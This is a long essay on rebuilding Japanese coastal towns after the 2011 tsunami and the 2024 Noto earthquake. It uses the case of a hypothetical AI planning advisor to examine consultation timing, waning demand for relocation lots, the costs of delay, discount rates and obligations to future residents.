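Before sending its summary to the council, an advisor could show the draft to several members of each affected group and ask them to mark the sentence that states their position. It would then ask them whether that sentence gives their reason or only their conclusion. If most of the members consulted from any group can't find their position, the advisor has to rewrite the summary. The summary can pass even if members dislike it or expect to lose.

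The groups should be chosen by how the plan affects people, and might include shore households, tenants, evacuees and the district that would take the evacuees in. Where a group is split, as in Okawa, each side needs its own readers. The advisor shouldn't rely only on the groups its model finds in the comments, because if the model overlooked the tenants, they would not be asked.

Software can do a first check. Zaghouani defines a measure of erasure, which grows when a summary omits important objections. For each objection, it multiplies the objection's importance by one minus its similarity to the closest clause in the summary:

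erasure = sum of importance × (1 − similarity to the closest clause)

Suppose the fishers' objection about moorings has an importance of 3 and its closest clause has a similarity of 0.4, while an objection about noise has an importance of 1 and its closest clause has a similarity of 0.9. Erasure is then 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.9. Adding a clause about moorings with a similarity of 0.9 reduces erasure to 0.4.

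Somebody has to set the importance, which raises the same dispute as setting the stakes in a weighted vote. Similarity can also mislead, since "the wall will block the moorings" and "the wall won't block the moorings" share nearly all their words. The fishers therefore still need to be asked, even when the score is low. Zaghouani would also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times per round, with up to two more challenges for people from small groups.

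The Los Angeles program would get a mixed result. The list of disagreements that staff published in spring quoted people on both sides of the arguments about gas and density, and those people could probably have recognized their views in it. A resident who wanted more housing or a buyout would not find that view in the final plan, which the state presented as evidence of "a community united".

In Koizumi, a summary saying that residents want both safety and a connection to the sea would also fail, even though nearly everyone could endorse it. It would leave out the reasons given by the man who felt a duty to later generations and the younger speaker who doubted that the wall would work. A summary that passed would have to include both reasons, and the council would then see that the same wall couldn't satisfy both people.

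## How long to keep the question open

Rebuilding takes years, and meanwhile people change their minds, find homes elsewhere or die. A summary in which every group recognizes its own position can be out of date a year later. An AI planning advisor therefore has to judge how long a town should keep discussing a plan and how much weight to give an old agreement.

In Kusakizaki, a neighbourhood on the southern edge of Kesennuma, an agreement to build a wall lasted about two and a half years. In May 2015 the city and local representatives settled on a 9.8-metre wall for the tiny fishing port of Kurauchi, at a cost of 1.3 billion yen. Critics then questioned its purpose, since it would protect only an abandoned field and the bank of a disused railway. The city reviewed the plan and dropped it in December 2017, according to *Tsunami-Stricken Town Resists “Great Wall” Mentality*. The neighbouring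 town of Minamisanriku had already finished a similar wall in almost the same setting, for 450 million yen.

It is unclear whether the people who agreed in 2015 changed their minds or other people raised the doubts. Minamisanriku didn't necessarily choose wrongly, since its residents may be glad to have their wall. But in 2017 Kesennuma could still cancel its plan, whereas Minamisanriku would have had to demolish a wall to reverse its decision.

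Waiting also did little harm in Kusakizaki, because there were no homes to rebuild behind the wall. The same two and a half years would have been much harder on Naiwan, where families were waiting to rebuild. An advisor should find out who is waiting for a decision before it recommends more discussion.

### Agreement and exhaustion

A resident consents once when she accepts a plan on a particular day, given what people knew then. Her consent lasts if she would accept the plan again today, knowing its current costs and dates and free to refuse without penalty. She may also have stopped objecting only because she is exhausted. An official relying on an attendance list may be unable to tell these situations apart.

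An advisor could ask a resident who agreed to the plan whether she would still choose it if changing it caused no delay. If she says yes, her consent has probably lasted. If she says no, she is accepting the plan to save time. A woman of 75 may sensibly prefer a mediocre lot next spring to a better one in four years, and the advisor shouldn't discount her choice. But the council shouldn't count it as evidence that she likes the plan.

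It also matters who caused the delay. If an agency can win agreement by delaying, it has less reason to listen. Opponents can use the same tactic by demanding more meetings until supporters stop coming. The advisor could keep a public record of each delay and its cause, so that neither side can wear the other down unnoticed.

More consultation doesn't always win the consent of exhausted residents. In the thesis *They don't understand how we feel*, Vainio (2020) asks why people in Tohoku, Japan's north-eastern region, stayed dissatisfied with a recovery that the government described as community-focused. Vainio spent 13 months in Miyagi in 2015 and 2016, interviewing 45 people from the disaster area and doing fieldwork in four coastal municipalities, including Onagawa. In all four municipalities, residents said of the authorities, "They don't understand how we feel."

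Many of these residents could follow the logic of the official plans. In Vainio's account, officials began by asking how the disaster had been possible and how to make the region less vulnerable, while residents began from their daily lives in what remained of their towns. Vainio therefore doubts that better procedures alone would have helped. Vainio titled a section on resignation "I don't expect anything from this government anymore".

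The interviews can't show how common this feeling was, and they took place while much of the region was still being rebuilt, when patience was probably at its lowest. But if Vainio is right, another round of meetings about an official plan may only tire people out. An advisor would do better to let residents say what they want to discuss.

### Onagawa's early decision

Onagawa is the best example in favor of deciding quickly. The tsunami killed 827 people there and destroyed about 70% of the buildings. According to a report for FCCJ, Japan's foreign correspondents' club, the town soon decided against a seawall, and some people think this is why it rebuilt so fast and so well. The railway station reopened in March 2015, and a shopping street followed.

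But according to The Japan Times, 1,867 residents moved out between March 2011 and December 2014, just over half of them to the nearby city of Ishinomaki. Some could no longer bear to wait in temporary housing. Others couldn't face daily reminders of the relatives they had lost, and a faster plan would not have kept them.

In Kikuchi (2015), *A Four-Year Recovery Review*, Mayor Yoshiaki Suda points out that the town's population would have fallen even without the tsunami. It had dropped from 18,000 in 1964 to about 10,000 in 2010, an average of 1.3% a year. At that pace the town would have lost about 5% of its people by the end of 2014. By mid-2015 it had lost 30%. Tsunami deaths account for about 8 percentage points of that loss, and departures for most of the rest.

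The early decision ended the argument about the wall, but preparing land for housing still took time. By June 2015, Onagawa had finished 250 of its 1,000 planned public homes. Crews had hit solid bedrock in the hills, which delayed some sites by three to six months, and the town had to negotiate with a huge number of landowners.

We can't know how many more people would have left Onagawa if the town had argued about a wall for years, even by comparing it with slower towns. Rikuzentakata, for example, took about a decade to raise its ground and kept about 80% of its population, but the tsunami had destroyed a smaller share of homes there than in Onagawa. An advisor should forecast when a family will have a finished house under each plan, because an early decision may bring that date forward only a little.

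### How demand for lots fell

When towns consulted their residents early, the answers soon changed. In *Changes in Intentions to Rebuild Homes and Their Causes*, Fumitake Meno of Japan's Building Research Institute tracks how many lots the municipalities planned to prepare for people building their own homes. Between December 2012 and March 2018, the number fell by 26% in Iwate, from 10,087 to 7,479, and by 42% in Miyagi, from 15,432 to 8,893. Planned public rental housing rose by only 4% in Iwate and 2% in Miyagi.

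Meno counts most of the remaining households as having rebuilt on their own, and their number grew by about as much as the number of lots fell. However, Meno calculated this number by subtracting the planned lots and public homes from the peak number of households in temporary housing, so it includes anyone who died, moved in with relatives or left the region.

Meno also shows how 2,613 households in one Iwate city answered three surveys. The table leaves out less common answers, such as repairing the old house.

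| Answer | September 2011 | April 2012 | June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective relocation | 336 | 462 | 325 |
| Rebuild on their own | 508 | 545 | 765 |
| Public housing | 264 | 504 | 563 |
| No answer | 1,282 | 889 | 559 |

If the city had built for everyone who wanted collective relocation in April 2012, it would have prepared 42% more lots than people wanted 14 months later. A plan based on the first survey would have come closer to the later number, but only by luck, since almost half of the households hadn't answered it.

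Meno suggests several reasons why demand for lots fell. At first people saw no land for sale outside the flooded area, so they asked for a public lot. Once they knew what the lots would be like, and other kinds of support had started, some looked for land themselves. Others gave up owning a home because they couldn't afford it, and some couldn't wait any longer. Meno's reasons are hypotheses, with no estimate of how many households each one applies to.

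The wait was long. At the end of December 2013, Iwate Prefecture had finished 96 of 8,513 planned lots. The prefecture's review of 2011 to 2018 reports 7,143 finished lots out of a plan that had shrunk to 7,477.

In June 2014 the national land ministry told towns to check carefully what people wanted before building, but accepted that lots might still end up empty through "changes in the movers' wishes". A town could put an empty lot to another use without triggering the rules on repaying subsidies if it showed that it had checked demand when it bought the land and when it started work, that it had offered the lot again to others entitled to move, and that the new use would help the recovery.

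As of March 2024, the ministry's table of relocation sites listed 8,336 finished lots from collective relocation, of which only 223, or 2.7%, were vacant. Repeated surveys and smaller plans are probably much of the reason the rate was so low. But the rate doesn't count households that would have taken a lot in 2013 and had left by the time it was ready.

An empty lot may also fill up later. Kondo and Lizarralde report that 342 of 1,401 lots in Ishinomaki's relocation areas, or 24%, were vacant. In the 2024 table, the city's rows add up to 77 vacant lots out of 1,427, or about 5%. Late arrivals may have filled the other lots, or the ministry may have stopped counting lots that the city had released for other uses.

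### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose 100 households ask for lots on a new site but only 60 will eventually move there, a drop similar to the one in Miyagi. The town doesn't know this yet. It can build all 100 lots now and end up with 40 empty, or spend two years finding out how many it needs and then build 60.

Let c be the cost of a lot, and d the cost to one household of waiting a year, in the same units. Building now wastes 40c. Waiting costs the 60 households two years each, or 120 household-years. So waiting is better only if

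120d < 40c, or d < c/3.

In other words, a year's delay has to cost a household less than a third of a lot.

Lots in the 2011 program cost an average of more than $600,000 each, including roads and retaining walls. At that price, the threshold would be more than $200,000 a year. Few people would value avoiding a year in temporary housing that highly, so waiting would seem better. But adding one more lot to a site under construction may cost much less. If it costs $90,000, the threshold falls to $30,000. If the town can also recover half of the $90,000 by selling the empty lots later, the threshold is $15,000, and many families might prefer not to wait.

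This calculation assumes that all 60 households are still there after two years. Suppose instead that 15 of them give up and leave at the end of the wait. The town now builds only 45 lots and saves 55c, but 15 households lose a home worth V to them and their neighbours. Waiting is better only if

120d + 15V < 55c.

If V equals c, the threshold is still a third of a lot. If a home there is worth twice the cost of its lot, the threshold drops to about a fifth. Once V exceeds about 3.7 times c, waiting is the worse choice even if the years in temporary housing are no burden to the other households.

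If V is less than c, each departure counts as a saving. The arithmetic is correct, but the government didn't set up the relocation program to save money by losing people. A council that accepts this result should say so publicly.

The town's records would also make the delay look better than it was. Of the 55 lots the town didn't build, 40 would have been empty and families would have lived on the other 15. The records would show only 100 requests and 45 arrivals, so an official could conclude that all 55 would have been empty. The real figures for Iwate and Miyagi have the same problem, because they combine people who never needed a lot with people who stopped waiting for one.

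A third option is to build in stages. If the town is confident that at least 50 households will come, it can build 50 lots now and offer them to households in the order of the list. If a household no longer wants a lot, the next one gets it, so all 50 fill up. Two years later the town builds the last ten. Only ten households wait, for a total of 20 household-years instead of 120, and no lot stands empty.

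Building in stages means contractors have to come back to the hillside, and neighbours who wanted to move together may move two years apart. It is still better than making everyone wait, unless the drawbacks of a second round of work outweigh 100 household-years of delay. An advisor should offer an option like this whenever the choice seems to be between building everything and building nothing.

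### What taking part achieved

Time spent on discussion is easier to justify if it leads to better plans. In 2012 researchers asked 80 university students to rate 16 relocation sites in two neighbouring municipalities. One municipality had looked for sites with its residents, while the other used land it had set aside for development before the disaster. The students preferred the sites that residents had helped to choose, which also had better access to the new transport network. However, the students weren't going to live there, and the municipalities may have differed in other ways, such as how much good land they had.

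Residents of Unosumai, a fishing village in the city of Kamaishi, had mixed feelings about taking part. For *Community Insights*, Ngulube, Tatano and Samaddar (2023) interviewed ten of them in 2022 and collected 21 questionnaires. Residents valued being able to choose between moving and rebuilding in place. They also persuaded the city to put the schools and kindergarten together on high ground, so that older pupils could help younger ones escape.

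But people in Unosumai also said that too many people having a say had dragged out the process, and that officials had listened to influential residents first. One woman said she and her husband never took part because they were mourning their daughter, and another resident thought planning had come "too soon after the disaster". The sample is small, and people were looking back over eleven years.

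Planning in Unosumai therefore began too early for some residents and took too long for others, so no single timetable would have suited both. A town can first settle what families need to know before they can build, such as the ground level, and leave decisions like the design of a memorial park until more of the bereaved are ready to join in. It can also reserve some lots for people who couldn't face the first round.

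More discussion is least likely to help when people disagree about the basic aims of a plan. Ubaura and Akiyama (2016), in *Planning Processes for Reconstruction with Citizen Participation After Large-Scale Disasters*, studied local meetings in the city of Miyako. They found the meetings a simple and effective way for residents to reach agreement, except on fundamental issues, where the meetings may even have made disagreement worse. An advisor should recommend keeping a question open only if it can name the fact or new option the town is waiting for. If both sides have explained their values and nobody has a new plan, the council should vote.

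Kondo and Lizarralde provide the most direct evidence on why people left the official process. They draw on surveys in 2014 and 2016 of people in nine municipalities who had found their own plots outside the planned areas. Most wanted to be safer from tsunamis. They avoided the raised town centres because building there was slow and they still felt uneasy about land that had flooded. They were generally satisfied to have rebuilt quickly, though some worried about money and felt isolated.

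Their choices changed the towns they left. In Rikuzentakata, more than 60% of landowners in the raised centre had no plans for a house or business there. New houses spread over farmland and forest. Some were built in areas at risk of landslides, so those families had exchanged one danger for another without any public discussion. Kondo saw poorer retaining walls and drainage in these areas than on the official sites.

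Kondo and Lizarralde blame centralized planning, but acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show causation. They also cite Kondo's earlier finding that the official plans hadn't influenced many survivors' decisions to move. There is some evidence that participation leads to better sites and gives people choices they value, but it hasn't been shown to keep them in town, and it may drive some away if it adds years to the wait.

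### Noto after 2024

Japan faced these choices again after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. Within a year, the region's official population had fallen by about 10%. Phone location data suggest even more people had left and not returned, according to Yamashita, Shibata and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Rural Planning Approach to Recovery from the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake*.

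Noto had been losing people for decades, so the first municipal plans concentrated new housing in the town centres, where a shrinking number of taxpayers could still afford to maintain it. In Najimi, a district of 11 hamlets in the city of Wajima, many residents wanted to stay near their fields. Most of the farmers who look after Shiroyone Senmaida, a hillside of more than a thousand small rice terraces and one of Japan's best-known landscapes, had lived in these hamlets. If they move to town, it is unclear who will farm the terraces.

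The hamlets had little experience making their own plans. Yamashita and colleagues visited at least 13 times between July 2024 and July 2025, starting with informal conversations instead of questionnaires to avoid burdening people. Eight hamlets then held workshops and wrote down 38 questions for the city. On 12 July 2025 the mayor answered them, along with 14 more from the audience, in front of 120 residents.

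Some residents had known little when the city first asked about housing. At the meeting, residents learned of restrictions by age, income and family structure that the city hadn't explained in detail in its questionnaire. Some had misunderstood how long they could stay in temporary housing. Residents heard that repairs to roads, rivers and farmland would take more than a few years. Anyone who had chosen a home before July 2025 might reasonably want to choose again.

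Yamashita and colleagues are describing their own project, and a meeting where a mayor answers questions isn't a change of plan. They expect more residents to settle outside the district, and want to find ways for those residents to keep looking after its fields and shrines. That would make the choice between staying and leaving less final.

Building wooden temporary homes with permanent use in mind also lets a city house families quickly and decide later how much more to build. According to the land ministry's progress report for the end of 2025, six municipalities have 1,579 such homes. The city of Suzu planned 490 new public homes and expected to keep more than 300 of the temporary ones, adjusting the numbers as residents' wishes became clearer. The drawback is that a site chosen in a hurry may become a permanent neighbourhood.

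Progress on the new public housing was slower. At the end of 2025 the municipalities needed 3,055 homes and expected to secure land for all of them, but contractors had started on only about 200. The first tenants were due to move in around the summer of 2026, two and a half years after the earthquake. Owners in the burnt-out market quarter of Wajima were to start rebuilding homes and shops between spring and summer that year.

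People's priorities may also change as a place recovers. Konishi, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes People Feel That a Place Has Recovered?*, surveyed 21,501 people across Japan in May 2024 and asked what should be working again at each stage of a recovery. Respondents chose electricity, water and communications for the early stages, then homes and shops, and finally festivals and tourism. Most were imagining a disaster they hadn't lived through. But if survivors think similarly, an advisor that asks them only in the first few months will hear about utilities and may wrongly conclude that festivals don't matter to them.

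### What an advisor should track

An advisor should record how much each part of a plan would cost to undo and how that cost will change. Cancelling a wall costs much less while it is a drawing than once the concrete is in place. An empty lot falls in between, because the town may still sell it. If the advisor lists these decisions separately, a council can settle those that families are waiting for and leave the irreversible ones open longer. This isn't always possible. In Naiwan, the most urgent decision, the height of the wall, was also one of the hardest to reverse.

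The advisor should also check who set each deadline, whether they have moved it before, and what happens if the town misses it. The three-year limit on seawall work in Kesennuma proved flexible, but a contractor's start date or the beginning of a school year may be harder to move. For a family in temporary housing, the real deadline may be the month they sign a lease in another city, so the advisor should ask how long they can wait.

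An agreement could also set conditions for reopening it. The Kusakizaki agreement might have stated what the wall would protect and what it would cost, and included a promise to review the plan if either changed. Without such conditions, a town has to choose between ignoring new facts and letting the losing side reopen the question whenever it likes. If the agreement set a date for one review before construction starts, opponents would have a fair chance and everyone else would know when the argument will end.

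The advisor should also keep count of the households that have left, because their departure can look like growing support. Suppose 50 of 100 households back a plan and 50 oppose it. If 20 of the opponents move away, support rises from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. The advisor should report support as both 50 of the 80 remaining households and 50 of the original 100.

It should then ask the 20 why they left and whether anything would bring them back. Asking also respects any say that evacuees may still have in the plan. If they left because of the plan, the council has a reason to review it before construction starts. But if they were tired of waiting, reopening the question could drive out more of the 80 who remain.

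## What is owed to future residents

The seawall will affect the safety, taxes and sea views of people who move to the town or are born there over the next 50 years. An advisor can't consult most of them now, although it can phone households that have left and ask what would bring them back.

Today's children are the easiest future residents to consult. A ten-year-old will be 60 when a new wall reaches the end of a 50-year life, so she will live with the decision longer than most of the people who vote on it. She can say what she wants now, though her answer may change by the time she is 30.

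Many of the people who will move in are already alive, so the plan affects whether they come, not whether they exist. Nobody knows who they are, but an advisor could ask similar people, such as recent arrivals or the grown-up children of evacuees. Newcomers can also see the wall before signing a lease, so in a weak sense they accept it by coming. But a nurse whose hospital transfers her there may have little choice about moving, and her children have no choice.

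Nobody can ask the unborn anything, and the plan itself affects which people will be born.

Most of the people who will live in a town a few decades from now may already be alive. Noto, a town on the peninsula where the 2024 earthquake struck, expects to have 7,259 residents in 2045, of whom 57.8% will be 65 or older, according to the town's recovery slides. That is about 4,200 people, all of them in their mid-forties or older today. An advisor could ask these people now what they want, rather than treat the residents of 2045 as unknowable.

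### A wall that changes who is born

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out a puzzle about the unborn in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large public project changes whom people meet and when they have children. After a few generations, everyone living in a place may be someone who wouldn't have existed without the project.

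Suppose a town builds a low sea wall instead of a high one because it is cheaper and keeps the beach. Two surfers meet on that beach and have a daughter, Aoi, in 2060. In 2100 a wave comes over the wall, injures Aoi and destroys her house. If the town had built the high wall, the beach would have disappeared, her parents would never have met, and Aoi wouldn't have existed. Her life is well worth living despite the injury. Does she have a complaint against the town?

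1. A choice wrongs someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. The low wall didn't leave Aoi worse off, because without it she wouldn't have existed.
3. So the town didn't wrong Aoi.

The same reasoning applies to anyone else in the flooded town who would not have existed without the low wall. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most people find the conclusion hard to accept, but philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

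Parfit's own reply is to compare outcomes rather than look for a person who was harmed. If the same number of people would live under either choice, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. If 1,000 people would live in the town in 2100 under either plan, the plan under which they lose their homes is worse, even if the two plans lead to different people living there.

But a wall can also change how many future residents there are. Suppose 1,000 people would live behind the high wall with a wellbeing of 6 out of 10, and 700 behind the low wall with a wellbeing of 8. The high wall gives a higher total (6,000 against 5,600) but a lower average. Parfit looked for a principle that would handle such cases but admitted he hadn't found one. The difficulty is milder for a town than for humanity, because most of the missing 300 would probably live elsewhere in Japan, so an advisor shouldn't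 count them as people who never existed.

Other philosophers reject the first step. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that causing someone pain or injury can harm her even if she owes her existence to the same act. James Woodward argues that an act can violate a person's rights without making her worse off overall. On these views, Aoi can complain about her injury even if she is glad to be alive. But every parent brings a child into a life that will include some injuries, so anyone who holds these views has to explain which injuries give the child a complaint.

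In *Voices from Another World* (2007), Caspar Hare draws attention to the duties that come with a job, using the example of an official who regulates car safety. Her rules make accidents less severe, but they also change who has accidents, so she may be unable to name any victim who is better off because of her. She has still done her job well, since the job was to look after accident victims, whoever they turn out to be. A planner likewise has to look after whoever lives behind the wall. Of all the replies, this one fits planning best, because planners already work for "the residents" rather than a list of names. It doesn't settle how much weight the unborn should get against people now in temporary housing.

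David Boonin accepts the conclusion, arguing in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014) that such choices don't wrong the people who owe their lives to them. Even if he is right, the town owes something to a child who is five now and will be 45 when the wave comes, so a council can't use the non-identity problem to dismiss everyone who will live in the town later. The problem matters most for effects more than a lifetime away and for plans that change how many people there will be.

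### The chance of a wave in a wall's lifetime

If a wave comes on average once in T years, and the chance is the same every year, the probability of at least one wave in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

| Average interval | Within the wall's 50 years | Within a newborn's 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 28% | 41% |
| 1,000 years | 5% | 8% |

The first row shows a typical Level 1 wave, which the wall should stop. The second shows a Level 2 wave, which the Waseda essay assumes comes about once in a thousand years. Officials give an interval of 100 to 200 years for Level 1 waves, so the chance of one within 50 years is between 22% and 39%. The Reconstruction Agency gives a shorter interval for the Sanriku coast, 30 to 40 years, which would put the chance above 70%.

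A baby born behind the wall has about a two-in-five chance of seeing a wave of the size expected once in 150 years. An advisor should give residents both figures, because "once in 150 years" alone can sound like somebody else's problem.

The formula also uses the same chance of a tsunami for every year, however recent the last one was, which may be wrong. A large earthquake releases strain that has to build up again, so a repeat on the same part of the fault may be less likely at first and more likely later. In that case, the survivors who argue about the wall face less risk than the table shows, and people born later face more. Other parts of the fault could still break at any time.

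### What a loss in 100 years is worth today

Economists convert future money into today's money by discounting it. At a yearly rate r, a loss L that the wall prevents t years from now is worth

L / (1 + r)ᵗ.

A loss of ¥10 billion in 100 years is worth about ¥0.2 billion today at a 4% discount rate, and about ¥3.7 billion at 1%. The choice of rate changes the result nearly twentyfold, and council members who never see the calculation won't know that anyone chose a rate.

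Japan's official discount rate for public works is 4%. The land ministry set it in 2004 with reference to inflation-adjusted government bond yields, which have fallen since. They averaged 0.96% from 2003 to 2022, and 1.58% over the thirty years to 2022. In 2023 the ministry kept the 4% rate "for now" so that officials could compare new projects with old ones, but allowed them to show results at 1% and 2% as well.

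Kiyoshi Kobayashi, a member of the ministry's expert committee, recalled that the 4% rate was a compromise because nobody had an established method, according to the committee's June 2023 minutes. Another member, Yoko Ogushi, had expected the ministry to make 2% the main rate and 4% the reference.

The discount rate is now likely to change. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that on 11 November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the land minister to finish reviewing how the government evaluates public works, including the discount rate, and to apply the result from fiscal 2027.

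A lower discount rate gives more weight to later residents, but it also makes more projects look worthwhile. According to the ministry's summary of a debate in Japan's upper house, one argument was that changing the rate is a quick way to loosen the standard for approving projects. The government plans to put less emphasis on cost-effectiveness and more on protecting lives and livelihoods, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Stop Focusing on Public Works Cost Effectiveness* (2026). So people who want to build more and people who worry about later generations may both ask for a lower rate. Those worried about later generations should also ask who will pay for the upkeep.

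None of this would have changed the wall in Koizumi, because Miyagi's officials did no cost-benefit analysis for recovery works. The farm ministry also discounts at 4% and exempts disaster recovery from its economic test. An advisor working on a recovery plan would have to do the calculation voluntarily.

### For and against discounting

The argument that persuades most economists is about investment. If a town can earn 4% a year, it can put aside ¥0.2 billion today and leave ¥10 billion for its residents in 100 years. Spending more than that on the wall would then be a bad way to help them. But this works only if someone sets up the fund and every council for a century leaves it alone. It also depends on the rate of return, since at 1% the ¥0.2 billion would grow to only about ¥0.54 billion.

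A second argument is that later people will probably be richer, so a given sum will matter less to them. The mathematician Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s led to a formula for this:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, η is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is a discount on later wellbeing simply because it is later. If δ is 0, η is 1.5 and g is 1%, the rate is 1.5%. If people in a declining fishing town become 0.5% poorer each year, the rate is −0.75%, and their later losses should count for more than the same losses today.

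According to the land ministry's comparison, Britain, Germany and Sweden use Ramsey's formula to set discount rates, while the United States, Canada, France and Australia start from market interest rates. In the minutes of May 2023, Eiji Ono, a member of the ministry's committee, said the formula is preferable in theory but hard to put numbers into.

The moral dispute is mainly about δ, the rate of pure time preference. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to care less about people's enjoyment because it comes later. Defenders of a positive δ answer that there may be nobody left to benefit. That is a good reason to estimate the chance that people will abandon the town, but this chance varies by place, so a single national rate can't capture it.

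Defenders of discounting future people's interests also say that we are allowed to care more about our own children than about distant descendants. Parfit replied that this can't justify a constant annual discount rate, because beyond a few generations we are hardly closer to one generation than to the next. The argument also fits public works badly, because most of the children who benefit are other people's.

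The best argument for discounting the interests of later residents (δ) is that without it, the present could owe the future almost everything. If a small sacrifice today helped every later generation a little, the total benefit would be enormous, and the next sacrifice would look just as worthwhile. The needs of families in temporary housing would always be deferred. But a council can openly limit what it asks of people now without pretending that later people matter less.

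Discounting deaths shows why that pretence is a problem. At 4%, 50 deaths in 100 years count the same as one death today. The investment argument works for Aoi's house, which a fund can pay for, but not for her death. Britain's Treasury has long used 3.5% for most costs and benefits but 1.5% for effects on health and life, because good health doesn't lose its value as people get richer. An advisor could go further and discount only the money, listing expected deaths by decade without a discount.

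### Fewer people to protect, fewer to pay

Noto town's population fell 39% between 1995 and 2020, from 25,590 to 15,687. It is forecast to fall to 7,259 by 2045, a 54% drop from 2020, or about 3% a year. The town warns in its slides that a disaster speeds up trends already under way.

Suppose a town considers a wall that costs ¥4 billion and prevents a ¥20 billion loss whenever a once-in-150-years wave comes. On average, the wall saves ¥133 million a year. The table shows the value of 50 years of savings, first if the town stays the same size and then if the possible loss shrinks by 3% a year along with the population.

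| Discount rate | Town keeps its size | Town shrinks 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | ¥2.9 billion | ¥1.8 billion |
| 2% | ¥4.2 billion | ¥2.4 billion |
| 1% | ¥5.2 billion | ¥2.8 billion |
| 0% | ¥6.7 billion | ¥3.4 billion |

In a stable town, the wall fails a cost-benefit test at the official discount rate of 4% but passes at 2%. In the shrinking town, it fails at every rate, even with no discounting. Lowering the rate from 4% to 2% adds ¥1.3 billion to the wall's value in the stable town, but at 2% the wall is worth ¥1.8 billion less in the shrinking town than in the stable one.

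Toshihiro Nagahama (2026), in a commentary on the government's economic council, reports that its private-sector members proposed reviewing the discount rate and ranking infrastructure by future population. For a town like Noto, the two proposals work against each other.

The two columns differ because a shrinking town has fewer people to protect, not because later residents count for less. An advisor should therefore show the population forecast separately instead of hiding it in a higher discount rate. The example also leaves out deaths, and some losses don't shrink with the town, such as the cost of replacing a flooded hospital, which is about the same even if half its patients have moved away.

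Upkeep makes the wall look worse. If it runs at 0.5% of the building cost each year, it comes to ¥20 million annually. If a town of Noto's size paid for this itself, the bill per resident under 65 would have been about ¥2,600 in 2020 and would be about ¥6,500 in 2045. The Waseda essay predicted in 2014 that seawalls would become hard to sustain and an excessive burden on communities. A prefecture can spread the expense over more people, but much of rural Japan is also losing population.

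The forecast also depends on the plan. If a council refuses to protect a town because it is forecast to be half empty by 2045, families with children have a reason to leave, and the forecast comes true. These families are already the most likely to go. The Japan Times reported that in the year of the earthquake, the population under 30 fell by about 12% in Wajima and 8% in Suzu, while the population over 70 fell by 4% and 5%. Many of those who left would have been the parents of the towns' next generation.

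A council could use the same feedback to defend almost any project by promising that it will keep people in town. The advisor can calculate how much a project would have to slow the town's population decline to justify its cost. At a discount rate of 1%, the wall in the example would have to slow the decline from 3% a year to about 1.2%. The council can then ask whether any wall has done that. Minami Kesennuma isn't an encouraging example, since people stayed away even after the city had raised the ground.

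### Youth panels, guardians and walls that can change

The simplest way to represent future residents is to ask today's young people. Noto town sent questionnaires for its recovery plan to middle and high school students as well as to everyone aged 18 or over. In July 2024 it began holding discussions with students, young adults and parents. The high school students in Koizumi had their own plan but no formal role. A youth panel with a right to a written answer would have given them a formal role.

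Teenagers are poor stand-ins for residents not yet born, because many will leave for work or university, and those who stay may want the town of their childhood back. They should speak for themselves, since they have claims of their own. An advisor could also ask them to answer its questions about rebuilding twice, once assuming they will stay and once assuming they will leave and might return.

Some governments appoint a guardian instead. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't block them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The government cited cost and the environment, so it is unclear how much difference Howe made. A guardian also depends on the politicians she is supposed to restrain. Israel's parliament created a similar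 commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one term.

Her other difficulty is working out what future residents will want. She can safely say that they will want to be alive and to afford the upkeep, but she knows no more than anyone else in Koizumi about whether they would give up a beach for a safer hospital.

Reversible designs partly avoid this difficulty, because they let later residents decide for themselves. Suppose a council is unsure whether its successors will want 8 metres or 11. Building to 11 now costs ¥1.5 billion extra. Alternatively, it can spend ¥0.5 billion extra on foundations strong enough for 11 metres, build to 8, and leave it to a later council to add the rest for ¥2 billion. If p is the chance that the later council will want the higher wall, the flexible design is cheaper on average when

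0.5 + 2p < 1.5, or p < 1/2.

The calculation leaves out discounting, which would favour the flexible design further. It also leaves out the risk that the wave comes before anyone has raised the wall, which counts against the flexible design.

Most designs are easier to change in one direction than the other. A town can add concrete later, but if it removes a wall, the beach may not come back. Similarly, it can build on an empty field at any time but can't easily clear a neighbourhood. Members of the land ministry's evaluation committee argued in 2025 that because public works take so long, plans and structures should change along with people's values and local wishes. A wall's foundations would have to allow for such changes from the start, because flexibility is much harder to add afterwards.

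### Speaking as a resident of 2060

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a Japanese economist, developed Future Design, a method in which some participants imagine living in a future year at their current age. They speak for that generation in negotiations with participants who represent the present. According to fiscal-policy slides reposted by WIC-Net, the method aims to bring out people's capacity to put later generations' interests before their own.

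In *Negotiating with the Future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a laboratory. Groups of three people played one after another, with each group representing a generation. The first group could take ¥3,600 or ¥2,700 and divide it among its members. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both amounts fell by ¥900 for the next group. Five successive groups would receive a total of ¥9,000 if they all took the larger sum, and ¥13,500 if they all took the smaller one.

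In some groups, the researchers asked one member to negotiate for future generations. About 60% of these groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28% of the groups without such a member. The negotiators were following instructions, but each had to persuade the other two members, who gave up real money.

The experiment leaves out any doubt about what the next generation wants, because everyone knew that the next group would prefer more yen. Later residents of a bay, however, may want a higher wall or a wider beach. The volunteer fireman in Koizumi who wanted the wall for later generations and the young speaker who opposed it would probably each keep their position if they spoke as residents of 2060.

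*Reconciling Intergenerational Conflicts with Imaginary Future Generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2019) describes how Yahaba, an inland town in Iwate, tried the method on real policy in 2015. Residents worked in small groups on a vision for the town in 2060. Some groups spoke as present residents and others as people living in 2060. After several separate meetings, the two kinds of group met to agree on a joint list of measures, which included more than half of the 2060 groups' proposals.

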